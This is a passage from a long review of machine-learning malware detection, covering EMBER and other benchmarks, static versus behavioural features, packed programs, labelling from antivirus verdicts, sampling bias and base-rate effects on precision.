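| EMBER2024, decision trees on updated EMBER features | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

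The rows are not strictly comparable. The MalDICT figures pool all predictions, while the EMBER2024 figures average the results for 92 tags, so a tag with a few dozen files counts as much as one with thousands. The decision trees for MalDICT also worked only on Windows programs. Still, within EMBER2024, the same kind of features gave a nearly perfect AUC for detection but did poorly at predicting behaviour tags. For the average tag, only about one in ten predictions was correct.

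There are several possible reasons, which the published results don't separate. Many tags have little training data, as Joyce and colleagues point out. The base-rate effect also lowers the precision of rare tags. Time adds to the difficulty, because MalDICT's training files entered the collection before July 2018 and its test files up to five years later. The features may also contain too little information about behaviour.

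The labels may also be at fault. MalDICT accepted a behaviour only if at least five unrelated antivirus products named it. When MalDICT checked this rule against SOREL's tags, 97% of the tags the rule assigned were correct, but it assigned only 25% of the tags it should have. MalDICT considers the omissions unimportant. That seems too generous for training a model, because a file that is a downloader is often labelled as not being one. Some of a model's apparent errors may then be correct predictions. The comparison is also somewhat circular, since SOREL's own tags come from antivirus names.

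Tags such as "backdoor" and "worm" are useful, but even if they were always correct, analysts would still need to know which registry entry to delete or which address to block. The hand-made labels for the seven families are more informative in this respect than the labels for the millions of files that followed.

Another approach is to publish reports of what programs did in a sandbox. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) describes a large set of these reports, with enough detail to train a reasonably accurate classifier. It leaves identifying general tactics and techniques in the reports as a challenge for other researchers, so a person or a tool must still interpret the recorded actions.

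### Rules that report capabilities

Mandiant's *capa*, a free tool from the security company's FLARE team, already does some of this interpretation. It uses rules written by expert reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions from its compiled code. Each rule describes a combination of clues that an analyst would recognise, such as a call to a particular Windows function, a number typical of a certain algorithm, or a piece of text. If a file contains the combination, the tool reports the corresponding capability.

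The output of *capa* resembles the list in the worked example. According to its documentation, the tool might suggest that a file is a backdoor, can install services or communicates over the web protocol HTTP. It also shows the matching ATT&CK techniques, and it accepts sandbox reports as well as program files. Mandiant recommends using it to sort unknown files and to guide a closer look at the code, so an analyst is still involved.

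These rules have reached a commercial product. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence (2026) announced new behaviour signatures that its customers can search for, and referred them to the tool's release notes for details. One signature covers a little-known way for malware to persist through the registry. Most published classifiers have weaker evidence of practical use.

But the tool succeeds without machine learning. Experts write a rule for each behaviour, much as they write signatures for known malware, and they have to add a rule whenever attackers find a new method. The tool can't report a behaviour that has no rule. Unlike an ordinary signature, though, one rule can apply to many unrelated families. The analyst can also check a finding by looking at the code that matched. Language-model agents now try to write fuller reports, as a later section describes.

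### When a verdict is enough

A binary score is the right output for a product that must decide within moments whether a program may start. If the model listed behaviours instead, the product would need another rule to turn that list into a decision. Researchers are therefore right to improve binary scores for this use.

An organisation can receive far more files than an analyst could examine. The one in Oak Ridge's cost model receives 125,000 a year, which would take an analyst who gets through 20 a week about 120 years. Some analysts also need little detail for part of their work. In the study by Yong Wong and colleagues, an analyst who compiled blocklists mainly needed to know whether a file was harming the client, so that the company could block it. One of Botacin's respondents said that the context of an infection matters for responding to an incident but not for writing detection rules.

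Analysts need more than a verdict once a malicious program may have run. Suppose the product blocks an attachment on one laptop, but a colleague opened the same attachment the day before, when the product still missed it. The team can't work out from the score how to clean the colleague's computer or which passwords to change.

Malware analysts have questions that a malicious-or-benign score doesn't answer, which is a convincing reason why they gain little from another detector with a slightly better AUC. But this gives a vendor little reason to reject the detector, since vendors' products already block files automatically based on a score.

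## What do the usual features record about a program, and what do they miss?

A model can learn only from what its features record. Most published malware classifiers use features that describe how a file is written, while analysts want to know what the program does. Smith and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from the study of programming languages, syntax and semantics, and illustrate semantics with a short loop much like this one:

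```
n = 0
while n < 500:
    n = n + 1
```

Syntax is the form of a program, its symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is the effect of running it. The loop `n = 0; while (n < 500) n++;` ends with n at 500. The single line `n = 500;` looks nothing like the loop but leaves n with the same value. Changing `<` to `>` in the loop alters one character, but then the loop never runs and n stays at 0. Comparing the three programs by the number of characters that differ would therefore match the two loops, even though the original loop and the single line have the same effect.

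A syntactic feature measures how a file is written or laid out, such as its size or how many zeros it contains. A behavioural feature measures what a program does to a system, such as making itself start at every reboot. Some features, such as the functions a program imports, fall in between. The sample program in Anderson and Roth's paper imports GetTickCount, a Windows function that returns the time since the computer started. A game can use it to time an animation, and malware can use it to detect that it is running in a sandbox that started a minute ago. The list of imports doesn't show how the program uses the function, or whether it ever calls it.

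### What EMBER records

The 2,351 numbers that describe a file in EMBER fall into eight groups. Oyama, Miyashita and Kokubo (2019), in *Identifying Useful Features for Malware Detection in the Ember Dataset*, looked for the most useful combinations. Smith and colleagues reprint the accuracy that each group reached on its own:

| Group | What it measures | Numbers per file | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
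| Imports | Which libraries and functions the program takes from elsewhere | 1,280 | 77.8% |
| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each section | 255 | 68.2% |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs | 256 | 68.1% |
| Byte entropy | Which byte values occur in orderly stretches and which in random-looking ones | 256 | 61.8% |
| Strings | Amount and kind of readable text, with counts of web addresses, file paths and registry keys | 104 | 61.4% |
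| General | File size, number of imports, presence of a digital signature and similar facts | 10 | 56.0% |
| Header | Build date, intended type of machine, version numbers | 62 | 52.9% |
| Exports | Functions that the program offers to other programs | 128 | 17.2% |
| All groups | | 2,351 | 92.7% |

The 17% accuracy for exports is odd because, with two equally common classes, reversing all the model's answers would make it 83% accurate. Perhaps the model also trained on EMBER's unlabelled files and could answer "unlabelled", but that is a guess. The other figures may have the same problem, since even 92.7% is low for EMBER. The table is therefore at best a rough guide to which feature groups matter.

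None of the feature groups records what the program does. The sample program's header gives a build date of 8 April 2013, almost four years before the program first appeared, but an author can write any date there. About 11% of the program's bytes are zeros. The strings group counts how often the text "HKEY_" occurs, because many registry paths begin with it. If a program contained one such path, the model would receive only the number 1, so it could not tell whether the path led to an entry that restarts malware or one that stores a window's size.

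For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues expanded the list to 2,568 numbers, all still computed without running the program. They now search for 76 kinds of text instead of four, and record details of the digital signature. They also count 88 kinds of errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malicious files are often malformed.

### Raw bytes and pictures

Researchers can also give a neural network the whole file instead of choosing features. One such network, MalConv, scans the bytes for short patterns that help it separate malware from benign files. Anderson and Roth trained it for ten days on two graphics processors, using the programs used to build the EMBER dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 92.2% of the malware, slightly less than their decision trees did after three hours of training on a laptop. According to Smith and colleagues, a later, modified version reached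 99.9% accuracy.

Such a network receives the program's code, so in principle it could learn something about behaviour. But methods that succeeded with photographs are awkward to apply to code. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and a grey value of 122 looks almost the same as 123. Smith and colleagues point out that a program's execution can jump to a distant part of the file, and that values differing by one can have unrelated meanings.

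Some researchers turn programs into pictures by treating each byte, a number from 0 to 255, as a shade of grey and arranging the bytes in rows. Pictures of files from the same malware family often have the same texture. MalImg, a collection of 9,458 such pictures, covers 25 families. A simple method that finds the three most similar pictures and takes a majority vote on the family classified 97% of the collection correctly.

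The texture of a byte picture can mislead a classifier. In *Novel Feature Extraction, Selection and Fusion for Effective Malware Family Classification*, Ahmadi, Ulyanov and colleagues (2015) show two files from different families that look almost alike as byte pictures. They also note that programs can contain actual pictures, such as icons, which several families may share. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on byte pictures relied on the header and learned nothing meaningful from the code and data.

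### Naming a family from its punctuation

Ahmadi and colleagues tested fourteen groups of features on the nine malware families in Microsoft's contest. Microsoft had removed the files' headers, so the features came from the raw bytes and from a disassembly, a translation of machine code into readable instructions. The accuracies below come from cross-validation, in which a model trains on four fifths of the files and classifies the remaining fifth, and the process repeats until every file has been classified.

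| Features | Numbers per file | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked keywords in the disassembly | 95 | 99.17% |
| Names of instructions | 93 | 99.07% |
| Calls to Windows functions | 796 | 98.43% |
| Byte counts | 256 | 98.08% |
| Symbols such as plus signs and square brackets | 8 | 96.84% |
| File size and starting address | 2 | 85.25% |

Of these features, calls to Windows functions are the closest to a program's behaviour, but they did slightly worse than the keywords. The symbols are less arbitrary than they seem, because Ahmadi and colleagues expected them to be common in code that hides which functions it calls. The last row is hard to justify in the same way, since it uses only the file's size and the memory address at which its bytes start.

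A fairer baseline for that 85% is about 27%, the accuracy of a model that always named the largest family, which has about 3,000 of the 10,868 labelled files. Smith and colleagues use 11%, the accuracy of a random guess among nine families, which is too generous a comparison. Still, two numbers that record almost nothing about what a program does should not raise accuracy from 27% to 85% unless the families in the collection are very easy to tell apart.

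Researchers still use these data with similar features. *A Hybrid Approach For Malware Classification Using Secondary Features Fusion* (Shahzad, Mustaqeem and Elahi, 2026) combines function calls with n-grams, short sequences of consecutive items, such as four bytes in a row.

### Seven numbers from the header

In *Selecting Features to Classify Malware*, Raman (2012), a security researcher at Adobe, looked for the smallest set of features that could detect malware. Raman reduced 645 features, taken from 100,000 malicious and 16,000 clean programs, to seven: the version number, the number of sections, the virtual size of the second section, the sizes of the export table and the resources, the address of the import table, and the size of the debug directory, which points to information that programmers use to find errors.

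Smith and colleagues report that these features detected 98.6% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 5.7%. Raman's slides give 98.21% accuracy and 6.7% false positives for the best model. The size of the debug directory alone gave an accuracy of 92%, but labelling every program malicious would have given 86%, because 86% of the programs were malicious.

The clean programs came with Windows, and Smith and colleagues suspect the model mainly separated Microsoft's programs from everyone else's. Microsoft's programs usually had a debug directory and a version number above zero, while most of the malware had version zero. An attacker could add a debug directory or change the version number within minutes.

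Adobe released the model as a free tool, and Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER's test files. It missed only 8% of the malware but wrongly flagged 53% of the benign programs. They leave open whether its training data were biased or just old. The pattern of errors suggests bias, at least in part, because a model that treated everything unlike Microsoft's software as malware would keep catching malware but also flag other companies' programs. One that was only out of date would probably miss more new malware. Either way, the model flagged too many benign programs for any company to use it on ordinary software.

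### Are these models learning signatures?

From such results, Smith and colleagues conclude that most of these models are an efficient way of learning signatures, meaning that they pick up surface patterns of known malware, as an analyst does when writing a signature. An attacker can then evade a model by changing the pattern, and the model has only a limited ability to recognise new malware. Smith and colleagues add that the most useful features differ between datasets, which would be surprising if the models had learned about programs' behaviour.

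That last point is weak because different features would be useful for the two datasets in any case. The Microsoft data have no headers and are used to classify malware by family, while EMBER has headers and is used to detect malware.

The high scores show that models did not need behaviour to do well on those files, but not that the models fail on new malware. Every family in Microsoft's contest appears in the training data, so the contest cannot settle that question. Surface features may also carry over to new malware, because malware writers still have reasons to disguise their code. In the Oak Ridge test, the learned endpoint tool caught far more of the new malicious programs than the signature tool did, without running them, so it had learned something more general than ordinary signatures.

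A better test uses malware families that are absent from the model's training data. Dambra, Han and colleagues ran such a test in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), using both static and dynamic features. They collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign programs. The static features included header fields, readable text and n-grams of bytes and instructions. For the dynamic features, they ran each program in a sandbox for up to five minutes and recorded what it did with files, processes, the registry and the network. They then tested the trained detectors on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families.

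| Test | Static | Dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware, known families (F1) | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Naming the family (F1) | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.865 |
| Share of malware detected, new families | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |

For known families, adding a record of what programs did made detection slightly worse and family naming slightly better. This is strong evidence against the idea that detectors need behavioural features to recognise familiar malware. (Hand-built static features also do well on EXE-Bench, a benchmark that a later section describes.)

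The static model found about 96% of the malware from families in its training data but 82% of the malware from new families, while the dynamic model stayed at around 90%. Smith and colleagues are therefore partly right, because static features are less reliable when the malware is new. But a model that still finds four fifths of such malware has learned more than a list of known patterns. The result also depends on the training files. When Dambra and colleagues trained on a smaller set in which some families were much more common than others, the static model found only 65% of the new malware and the dynamic model 86%. Because the test files are all malicious, these figures do not show how many false alarms the models would raise.

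The comparison is less clear-cut than the labels "static" and "dynamic" suggest. More than 60,000 of the dynamic features record the names or extensions of particular files, and another 28,000 the names of particular processes. A model that recognises malware by the name of a file it creates has learned a signature too, even though somebody had to run the program to get it. Many recordings were also incomplete. (A later section discusses this problem, and the objection that most of the malware was easy to recognise.)

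Behavioural features may be worth having even when they do not improve the score. In the detector that combined all the features, changes to the registry were the second most useful group, after byte n-grams. Dambra and colleagues explain that many malware families edit the same registry entries to start automatically or to disable security functions, which benign programs have no need to do. An analyst can act on a registry entry, whereas the byte n-grams that contributed most to the score are hard to interpret.

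### Packed programs

Static features also record less of a program when its author hides the code with a packer. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores the original in memory when the file runs. Until then, most of the readable instructions belong to the packer. Some packers never restore the whole program at once, only the fragment that is about to run. Makers of legitimate software also use packers, to protect their code from copying. Among the files one security company received from customers, about 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign software were packed.

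Many researchers assumed that static models could not work on packed files, or that they succeeded only by treating packing as a sign of malware. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested these assumptions in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020). They ran about 50,000 programs through nine existing packers, producing about 290,000 packed files with known contents.

Models learned to treat packing as a sign of malware when the malicious training files were packed and the benign ones were not. One such model wrongly flagged 23% of packed benign programs but under 3% of unpacked ones. In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used one set of packers for all the benign training files and another for all the malicious ones, then swapped the sets for the test. Accuracy fell below 13%, far worse than guessing, because the model had learned to recognise the packers.

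Static detection was still possible on packed programs. When benign and malicious training files came from the same packers, the model wrongly flagged about 12% of the benign files and missed 11% of the malware. Most packers leave parts of a program unchanged, often including the headers of compressed archives stored inside it. Such archives were more common in the benign programs, which helps a classifier even though an archive is no evidence of what the program does.

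When a packer was missing from the training data, the model's false-positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the nine packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. A model trained on its output still reached 73% accuracy, but only because file size and entropy differed between the benign and malicious programs. Without those two features, and with n-grams and strings chosen from a balanced set of files, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

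Dambra and colleagues found no correlation between the share of packed files in a malware family and a static model's accuracy on that family. This is compatible with the results above because their correlation covers only malware. A model that classified files as malware because they were packed would do very well on packed malware but raise false alarms on packed benign programs. The finding also concerns packers that anyone can obtain, and Dambra and colleagues accept that a packer designed to defeat static models could do more harm.

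Commercial models have made the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a commercial packer, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Six of the engines on VirusTotal used machine learning with static features, according to their makers. At least five of the six flagged 553 of these harmless programs. Vendors were already selling these engines, so errors on packed files cannot by themselves explain why published models remain unused. Vendors can also correct some errors using their data on files' reputations.

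### Graphs of a program

Analysts can recover more of a program's meaning without running it, often starting with its control-flow graph. Each node in the graph is a basic block, a run of instructions that the computer always enters at the beginning and leaves at the end. Arrows show which block can follow which. In the loop from the beginning of this section, block A sets n to 0, B tests whether n is below 500, C adds 1 to n, and D is the end. Arrows lead from A to B, from B to C and D, and from C back to B.

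Data-flow analysis uses this graph to work out what can be true at each point. For every block *b*, it solves two equations:

in(*b*) = all the states that can arrive from the blocks leading to *b*

out(*b*) = the result of applying *b*'s instructions to in(*b*)

In the example, n can only be 0 when it first reaches the test. Block C turns it into 1 and returns it to the test, which can now receive 0 or 1. After about 500 rounds, the possible values are all the numbers from 0 to 500, and another round adds no new values. Only 500 fails the test, so n must be 500 at the end. The analysis would give the same result for the line `n = 500`. Applied to malware, the method could show that what a user types ends up in a message to a web address, which is much closer to what an analyst wants to know than a count of imports.

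Practical tools approximate to avoid spending five hundred rounds on three lines of code. They might record only that n is never negative, for example, but this can discard the information needed for the answer. Symbolic execution, a related method, treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which inputs lead to which result. It has to follow each path separately, and a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has over a billion paths.

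These methods also need a correct disassembly, so a packed program must be unpacked first. Ahmadi and colleagues avoided unpacking because it takes a lot of work and custom packers are especially difficult. Unpacking and disassembly are also too slow for a classifier that must score a new file in milliseconds.

Most classifiers need a fixed-length list of numbers, so even a finished graph must still be converted. One program may have 50 blocks and another 50,000, and the blocks have no natural order. Counting blocks and arrows gives a list of the right length but discards the connections, which carry most of the meaning. Smith and colleagues recommend features based on these graphs but admit that converting them without such losses is difficult, and they do not test whether the features would improve detection. Raff and Nicholas call graphs the most expressive but least used way to represent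 a program. EMBER is of little help to researchers who want to use graphs, because it includes its eight groups of numbers but not the programs, and nobody can rebuild a control-flow graph from byte counts.

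## Why are benchmark datasets easier than the files a company meets?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled files, or of features taken from them, on which researchers compare their models. A company learns little from a high benchmark score if its own files are harder to classify. They usually are, largely because of how people build benchmarks. Most of the builders' choices, some of them forced by law or cost, remove difficult files.

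### Building a benchmark

Malware is easy to obtain. The public collection VirusShare has more than 41 million files to download, and VirusTotal sells access to the files its users upload, but users don't choose those files at random. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) decline to treat VirusTotal's uploads as a random sample of the files people meet in practice. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026), who both work at the security company CrowdStrike, write that they know of files that existed for months or years without reaching any service like VirusTotal. The missing files presumably include much of the malware that attackers write for a single victim, which is also the malware that existing products have the least information about.

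Benign programs are harder to collect, because copyright usually prevents researchers from sharing them. Some researchers used the programs that came with Windows. Anderson and Roth report that PE-Miner, an early detector, used nearly 16,000 malicious files but only 1,447 benign ones, all from the operating system. A company's computers also hold accounting software, printer drivers and tools written by its own staff. A model whose only benign examples came from Windows may classify all of these as malware, as Adobe's tool probably did.

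Labelling rules can also make a dataset easier by leaving out many of the files on which antivirus engines disagree. Anderson and Roth labelled a file in EMBER malicious only if more than 40 of VirusTotal's engines flagged it, and benign only if none did. They call the result a relatively easy dataset. A program that twelve engines flagged got neither label, although it would probably count as malware in EMBER2024, which requires detections from only five unrelated products.

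There is no obviously right number of antivirus engines that must flag an app before it is labelled malware. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four, after comparing the performance of classifiers trained on labels from several thresholds. That procedure favours labels that are easy to learn, which are not necessarily the most accurate.

A strict labelling rule leaves many files classed as neither malicious nor benign, and dataset builders usually drop them. A company's product still has to classify a file when other products disagree about it. As an invented example, suppose a product receives 1,000 new files, and its model misclassifies 1% of the 900 clear cases and 20% of the 100 disputed ones. A benchmark without the disputed files would show an error rate of 1%, but the model makes 29 errors on the company's files, or 2.9%. A later section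 gives measured figures for detectors that use behaviour.

The contrast is probably greater for a classifier inside a product, which scores only the files that blocklists and signatures left undecided.

Dataset builders also choose the proportion of malicious files. Half the files in EMBER2024's test set are malicious. Alharbi and Syed cite a ratio of about one malicious file to 55 benign ones as closer to what companies' endpoints report. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, changing to that ratio would lower the EMBER2024 model's precision from 99% to 63%.

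Some choices make the task harder. Joyce and colleagues discarded a file if it was nearly identical to one they had already picked from the same week, so that a model's score would not count the same program many times. But they compared files only within a week, so a test file may still have a near copy in the training data.

### Learning to agree with antivirus products

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. If antivirus engines supply the labels, a model scores best by predicting what the engines will agree on. Smith and colleagues therefore expect models trained on such data to reproduce signature-based detectors.

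Using antivirus engines' verdicts as labels does the most harm when every engine is wrong, because a malicious program that they all miss enters the benchmark as benign. If it is in the test data, a correct detection counts as a false alarm. If it is in the training data, the model learns to classify similar programs as benign. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a set of Android malware labeled from experts' technical reports, which includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine flagged. By contrast, more than 42 engines flagged even the least-detected samples of Cookiethief, a better-known family.

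Models trained on recent benchmarks imitate more than signature-based detectors, however. Most of the products behind EMBER2024's labels already use machine learning, according to the CrowdStrike members of Joyce and colleagues' team. The team also collected the final scan results at least 90 days after each file's first upload, which gave vendors time to correct early mistakes. A model that could predict those later verdicts on the first day would be valuable, but this benchmark couldn't show that it was better than the engines' eventual consensus.

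### The registry case

Smith and colleagues' experiment with the Windows registry, cited earlier as an example of a misleading score, also shows how a reasonable labelling rule can accidentally make a task easy. The data included only 200 entries from malware, compared with about 136,000 distinct entries from the corporate network. The corporate entries came from roughly 20 million records, each of one entry on one machine at a particular time.

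A typical entry contains a command such as `C:\Windows\System32\svchost.exe -k netsvcs`. Smith and colleagues wrote software that separated the launching program (here svchost.exe) from whatever it launches, and treated each folder name in the path as a separate word. This produced a table with more than 12,000 columns, and nearly all of its values were zero. They then reduced the number of columns with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps most of the information.

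The first labels covered only widespread entries, meaning those found on many machines, which were labeled benign, and entries that the malware had modified. Smith and colleagues considered the resulting AUC of 0.99 too good and looked for a simpler explanation. The widespread entries mostly belong to Windows and its drivers and point to system folders. Most of the malware's entries pointed to the folders of users and ordinary programs, so a crude keyword rule could reach 0.85.

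The labelling had left out uncommon entries that the malware hadn't touched. One of these might start an updater for a program that only three employees use. Such entries are benign but resemble the malware's entries much more than Windows' own entries do. When Smith and colleagues included them as benign, the keyword rule fell to 0.53, but the model still reached 0.96.

The model had learned patterns that the keyword rule could not express, but it is unclear how many of them concerned malware. All the malicious entries still came from a sandbox and the others from office computers, so the model could have recognised traces of the sandbox, such as an unusual folder name. Smith and colleagues had noticed in the first round that the malicious examples came from specific machines and were easy to identify. They also point out that cross-validation tends to overestimate performance, that their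 200 entries can't cover every way malware misuses legitimate software, and that malware also does harmless things, so some entries labelled malicious may be harmless.

Even at face value, 0.96 means that, on average, 4% of the 136,000 benign entries, or about 5,400, score higher than a malicious one. An analyst working down the list from the top would have to read many harmless entries.

The crude rule is the part of this experiment most worth copying. It takes minutes to write, and if it scores nearly as well as the model, the data are too easy to show what the model can do. If it scores much worse, the data may still contain another shortcut that nobody has tested.

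### EMBER from 2017 to 2024

The first EMBER model had an AUC of 0.99911, and later models left even less room for improvement. Smith and colleagues cite one that detected 99.4% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and another with an accuracy of 99.9%. Scores this high make it hard to show that a new method is better than an old one.

For the second version, the builders deliberately chose files from 2018 that are harder for machine learning. CAMLIS's *EMBER Improvements* (2019), the summary of a conference talk, adds that they also removed the worst outliers and reduced the number of duplicates. Smith and colleagues report a baseline result of 86.8% on the new data without naming the measure. It is presumably the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which was 93% on the 2017 data. If so, the share of missed malware nearly doubled. Elastic, which now owns Endgame, warns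 on the dataset's page that the change in selection makes the two years hard to compare. A model may do worse on the 2018 files because they were chosen to be harder, not because they are newer.

EMBER2024 has an ordinary test set and a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. No engine on VirusTotal flagged these files at first, but enough did to label them malicious when they scanned the files again at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues tested their model on these files together with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set. The last column of the table is 1 minus the AUC, which is the average share of benign files that score higher than a malicious one.

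| Test files | AUC | Benign files that outscore a malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 2017 | 0.9991 | 0.09% |
| EMBER, 2018 | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| EMBER2024, ordinary test | 0.995 or 0.997 | 0.5% or 0.3% |
| EMBER2024, ordinary test, Windows programs only | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| EMBER2024, challenge set | 0.954 | 4.6% |

(The paper gives 0.9949 in its text and 0.9969 in a table, apparently for the same model and test.)

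On Windows programs, then, the ordinary test is no harder than the 2018 one, though the comparison is loose because the newer model had more training files and more features. The lower score for all files comes largely from the other formats that EMBER2024 added, especially Android apps, on which the same model reached only 0.973. Researchers still use the ordinary result as a reference point. For example, *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (November 2026) cites the detection rate of 94.48% at 1% false positives.

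The challenge set is much harder than the ordinary test set. Joyce and colleagues prefer to measure performance on it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.57 on the challenge set. That drop exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because precision depends on the share of malicious files, which is only 2% in the challenge test. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on that share, and by that measure ranking errors are about nine or fifteen times as common on the challenge set, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

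Joyce and colleagues also tested the model on 2,709 ordinary test files from 75 malware families that are missing from the training data. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, even though less than 1% of the files in this evaluation were malicious. The model therefore detected new families far better than it detected malware that had already evaded the antivirus engines.

Of the files in public benchmarks, the challenge files most closely resemble those that reach a classifier after the other defences have filtered out what they detect. But they include only malware that at least five unrelated products had recognised by the final scan. Malware that no product had recognised by then could have entered the dataset as benign.

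### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Researchers also make mistakes when they use a dataset, however carefully it was built. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) listed ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The table lists the pitfalls that matter most for malware detection.

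| Pitfall | An example from malware detection | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Malicious and benign files come from different places | 90% |
| Data snooping | The model trains on files newer than those in the test | 73% |
| Unsuitable measures | The paper reports only accuracy although malware is rare | Over half |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector under realistic conditions | Over half |
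| Spurious correlations | The model recognises where a file came from | 20% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The paper calls 1% false positives low without counting the alarms | 10% |

The first four figures include papers with a partial problem, and the last two count only clear cases. Only six of the papers were about malware detection, so the percentages describe security research in general. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had criticised. Forty-nine answered, and all of them agreed that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper.

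Arp and colleagues also object to the practice of dropping files with disputed labels. They accept cleaning up doubtful labels in the training data, but say that such files must stay in the test data because removing them is a form of sampling bias.

One study measured the effects of sampling bias using AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. A randomly chosen app from the collection has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who simply draws benign and malicious apps from the collection will therefore get them mostly from different stores.

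Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese stores in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. The researchers trained the same simple kind of classifier on both, using the features of two published detectors.

| Features and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
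| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With the DREBIN features, the share of missed malware rose from under 4% to over 15% when the malware came from Google Play, though accuracy barely changed. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Malware on Google Play has also got past Google's own checks and may be harder to recognise, which could explain some of the increase.

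EMBER2024 may contain a similar shortcut. Raff and Kapoor compared the build date in the header of each of its Windows programs with the date the program first appeared on VirusTotal. The median gap was about 200 days for benign programs and more than eight and a half years for malicious ones. Some attackers falsify build dates, so the difference may reflect a real feature of malware, but an attacker could remove this clue by writing in a recent date. A wrong date also isn't good evidence by itself, because 24% of the benign training files have an obviously bad date by Raff and Kapoor's strict test, compared with 45% of the malicious ones.

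Models trained on one Windows dataset also have trouble with others. According to *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), models trained on EMBER-style features did substantially worse on ERMDS, a collection with many disguised files. Adding ERMDS to the training data made the models worse on SOREL, another large benchmark. A company can't assume its files resemble any of these collections.

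Research on network intrusion detection has the same problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, November 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.997 on the usual test with CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset. That test assigns records of network traffic to training and test data at random. A single attack can produce thousands of similar records, so most test records resemble ones the model was trained on. When Campos put all records from each attack campaign in either the training data or the test data, the best F1 score was 0.596, and the model missed more than half of the attack traffic.

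Leakage between training and test data explains only part of that drop. On a version of the dataset with labels and records corrected by other researchers, the best model reached 0.949 under the strict test. The original data evidently contained many errors, which the nearly perfect score on the random split had hidden.

### Why companies do not publish better data

Large security companies have far better data than universities do, because their products run on customers' machines and report the malware that attackers are currently spreading. Joyce and colleagues note that these companies also exchange files with one another under private agreements. But even the companies' data is incomplete, for reasons Raff and Kapoor describe as competitive, technical and legal.

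The law is the most obvious obstacle to publishing a dataset. Copyright protects most benign programs. VirusTotal lets customers download files in bulk but not share them, and it also restricts publishing individual vendors' verdicts. EMBER therefore contains features and fingerprints of files, not the files themselves. Seven years after its release, its builders wrote that they still could not legally share the benign files.

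Files from customers' computers also raise privacy problems. A document or an in-house program can reveal a lot about the company it came from, and removing the identifying parts may remove information needed to classify the file.

Companies also have their own reasons to withhold files, and many treat their malware collections as property. The CrowdStrike members of Joyce and colleagues' team mention needing to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers, and Smith and colleagues warn that malware writers could study a published dataset and change their programs to defeat the models trained on it. This last argument is weaker than the legal ones, since attackers can already test their files against real antivirus products. But a vendor that published its hardest cases would show attackers which files are hard for its product to classify, and its competitors would get the data free.

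Anderson and Roth point out that sharing live malware is also dangerous, because people without security training may infect their own machines. To avoid this, SOREL's builders disarmed the malicious programs before releasing them. EMBER2024 has a supplement with the code of 16.3 million functions from malicious files, which gives researchers more to work with than byte counts, but neither release helps with benign programs.

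Joyce and colleagues also published the software they used to build EMBER2024, so others can repeat the process with newer files. Anyone who does so needs paid access to VirusTotal, and the new dataset will again contain only files that somebody chose to upload there.

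## How far does a benchmark score fall with rare malware, passing time and evasion?

Half of the files in EMBER's test set are malicious. Anderson and Roth trained their model on files that first appeared by October 2017 and tested it on files from the next two months. No attacker had altered those files to evade the model. In a company, malware makes up a far smaller share of files, the same model may be in use for years, and attackers test their files against the company's defences first.

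### When one file in ten thousand is malicious

The first section's example assumed that about one new file in a hundred is malicious, but the calculation works for any share. If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The numerator is the share of all files that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign but flagged by mistake. Suppose a large organisation runs EMBER's original model on a million files, of which 100 are malicious. As in the first section, the model detects 98% of malicious files at a 1% false positive rate and 93% at 0.1%.

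| Threshold | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 98 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% false positives | 93 | 1,000 | 8.5% |

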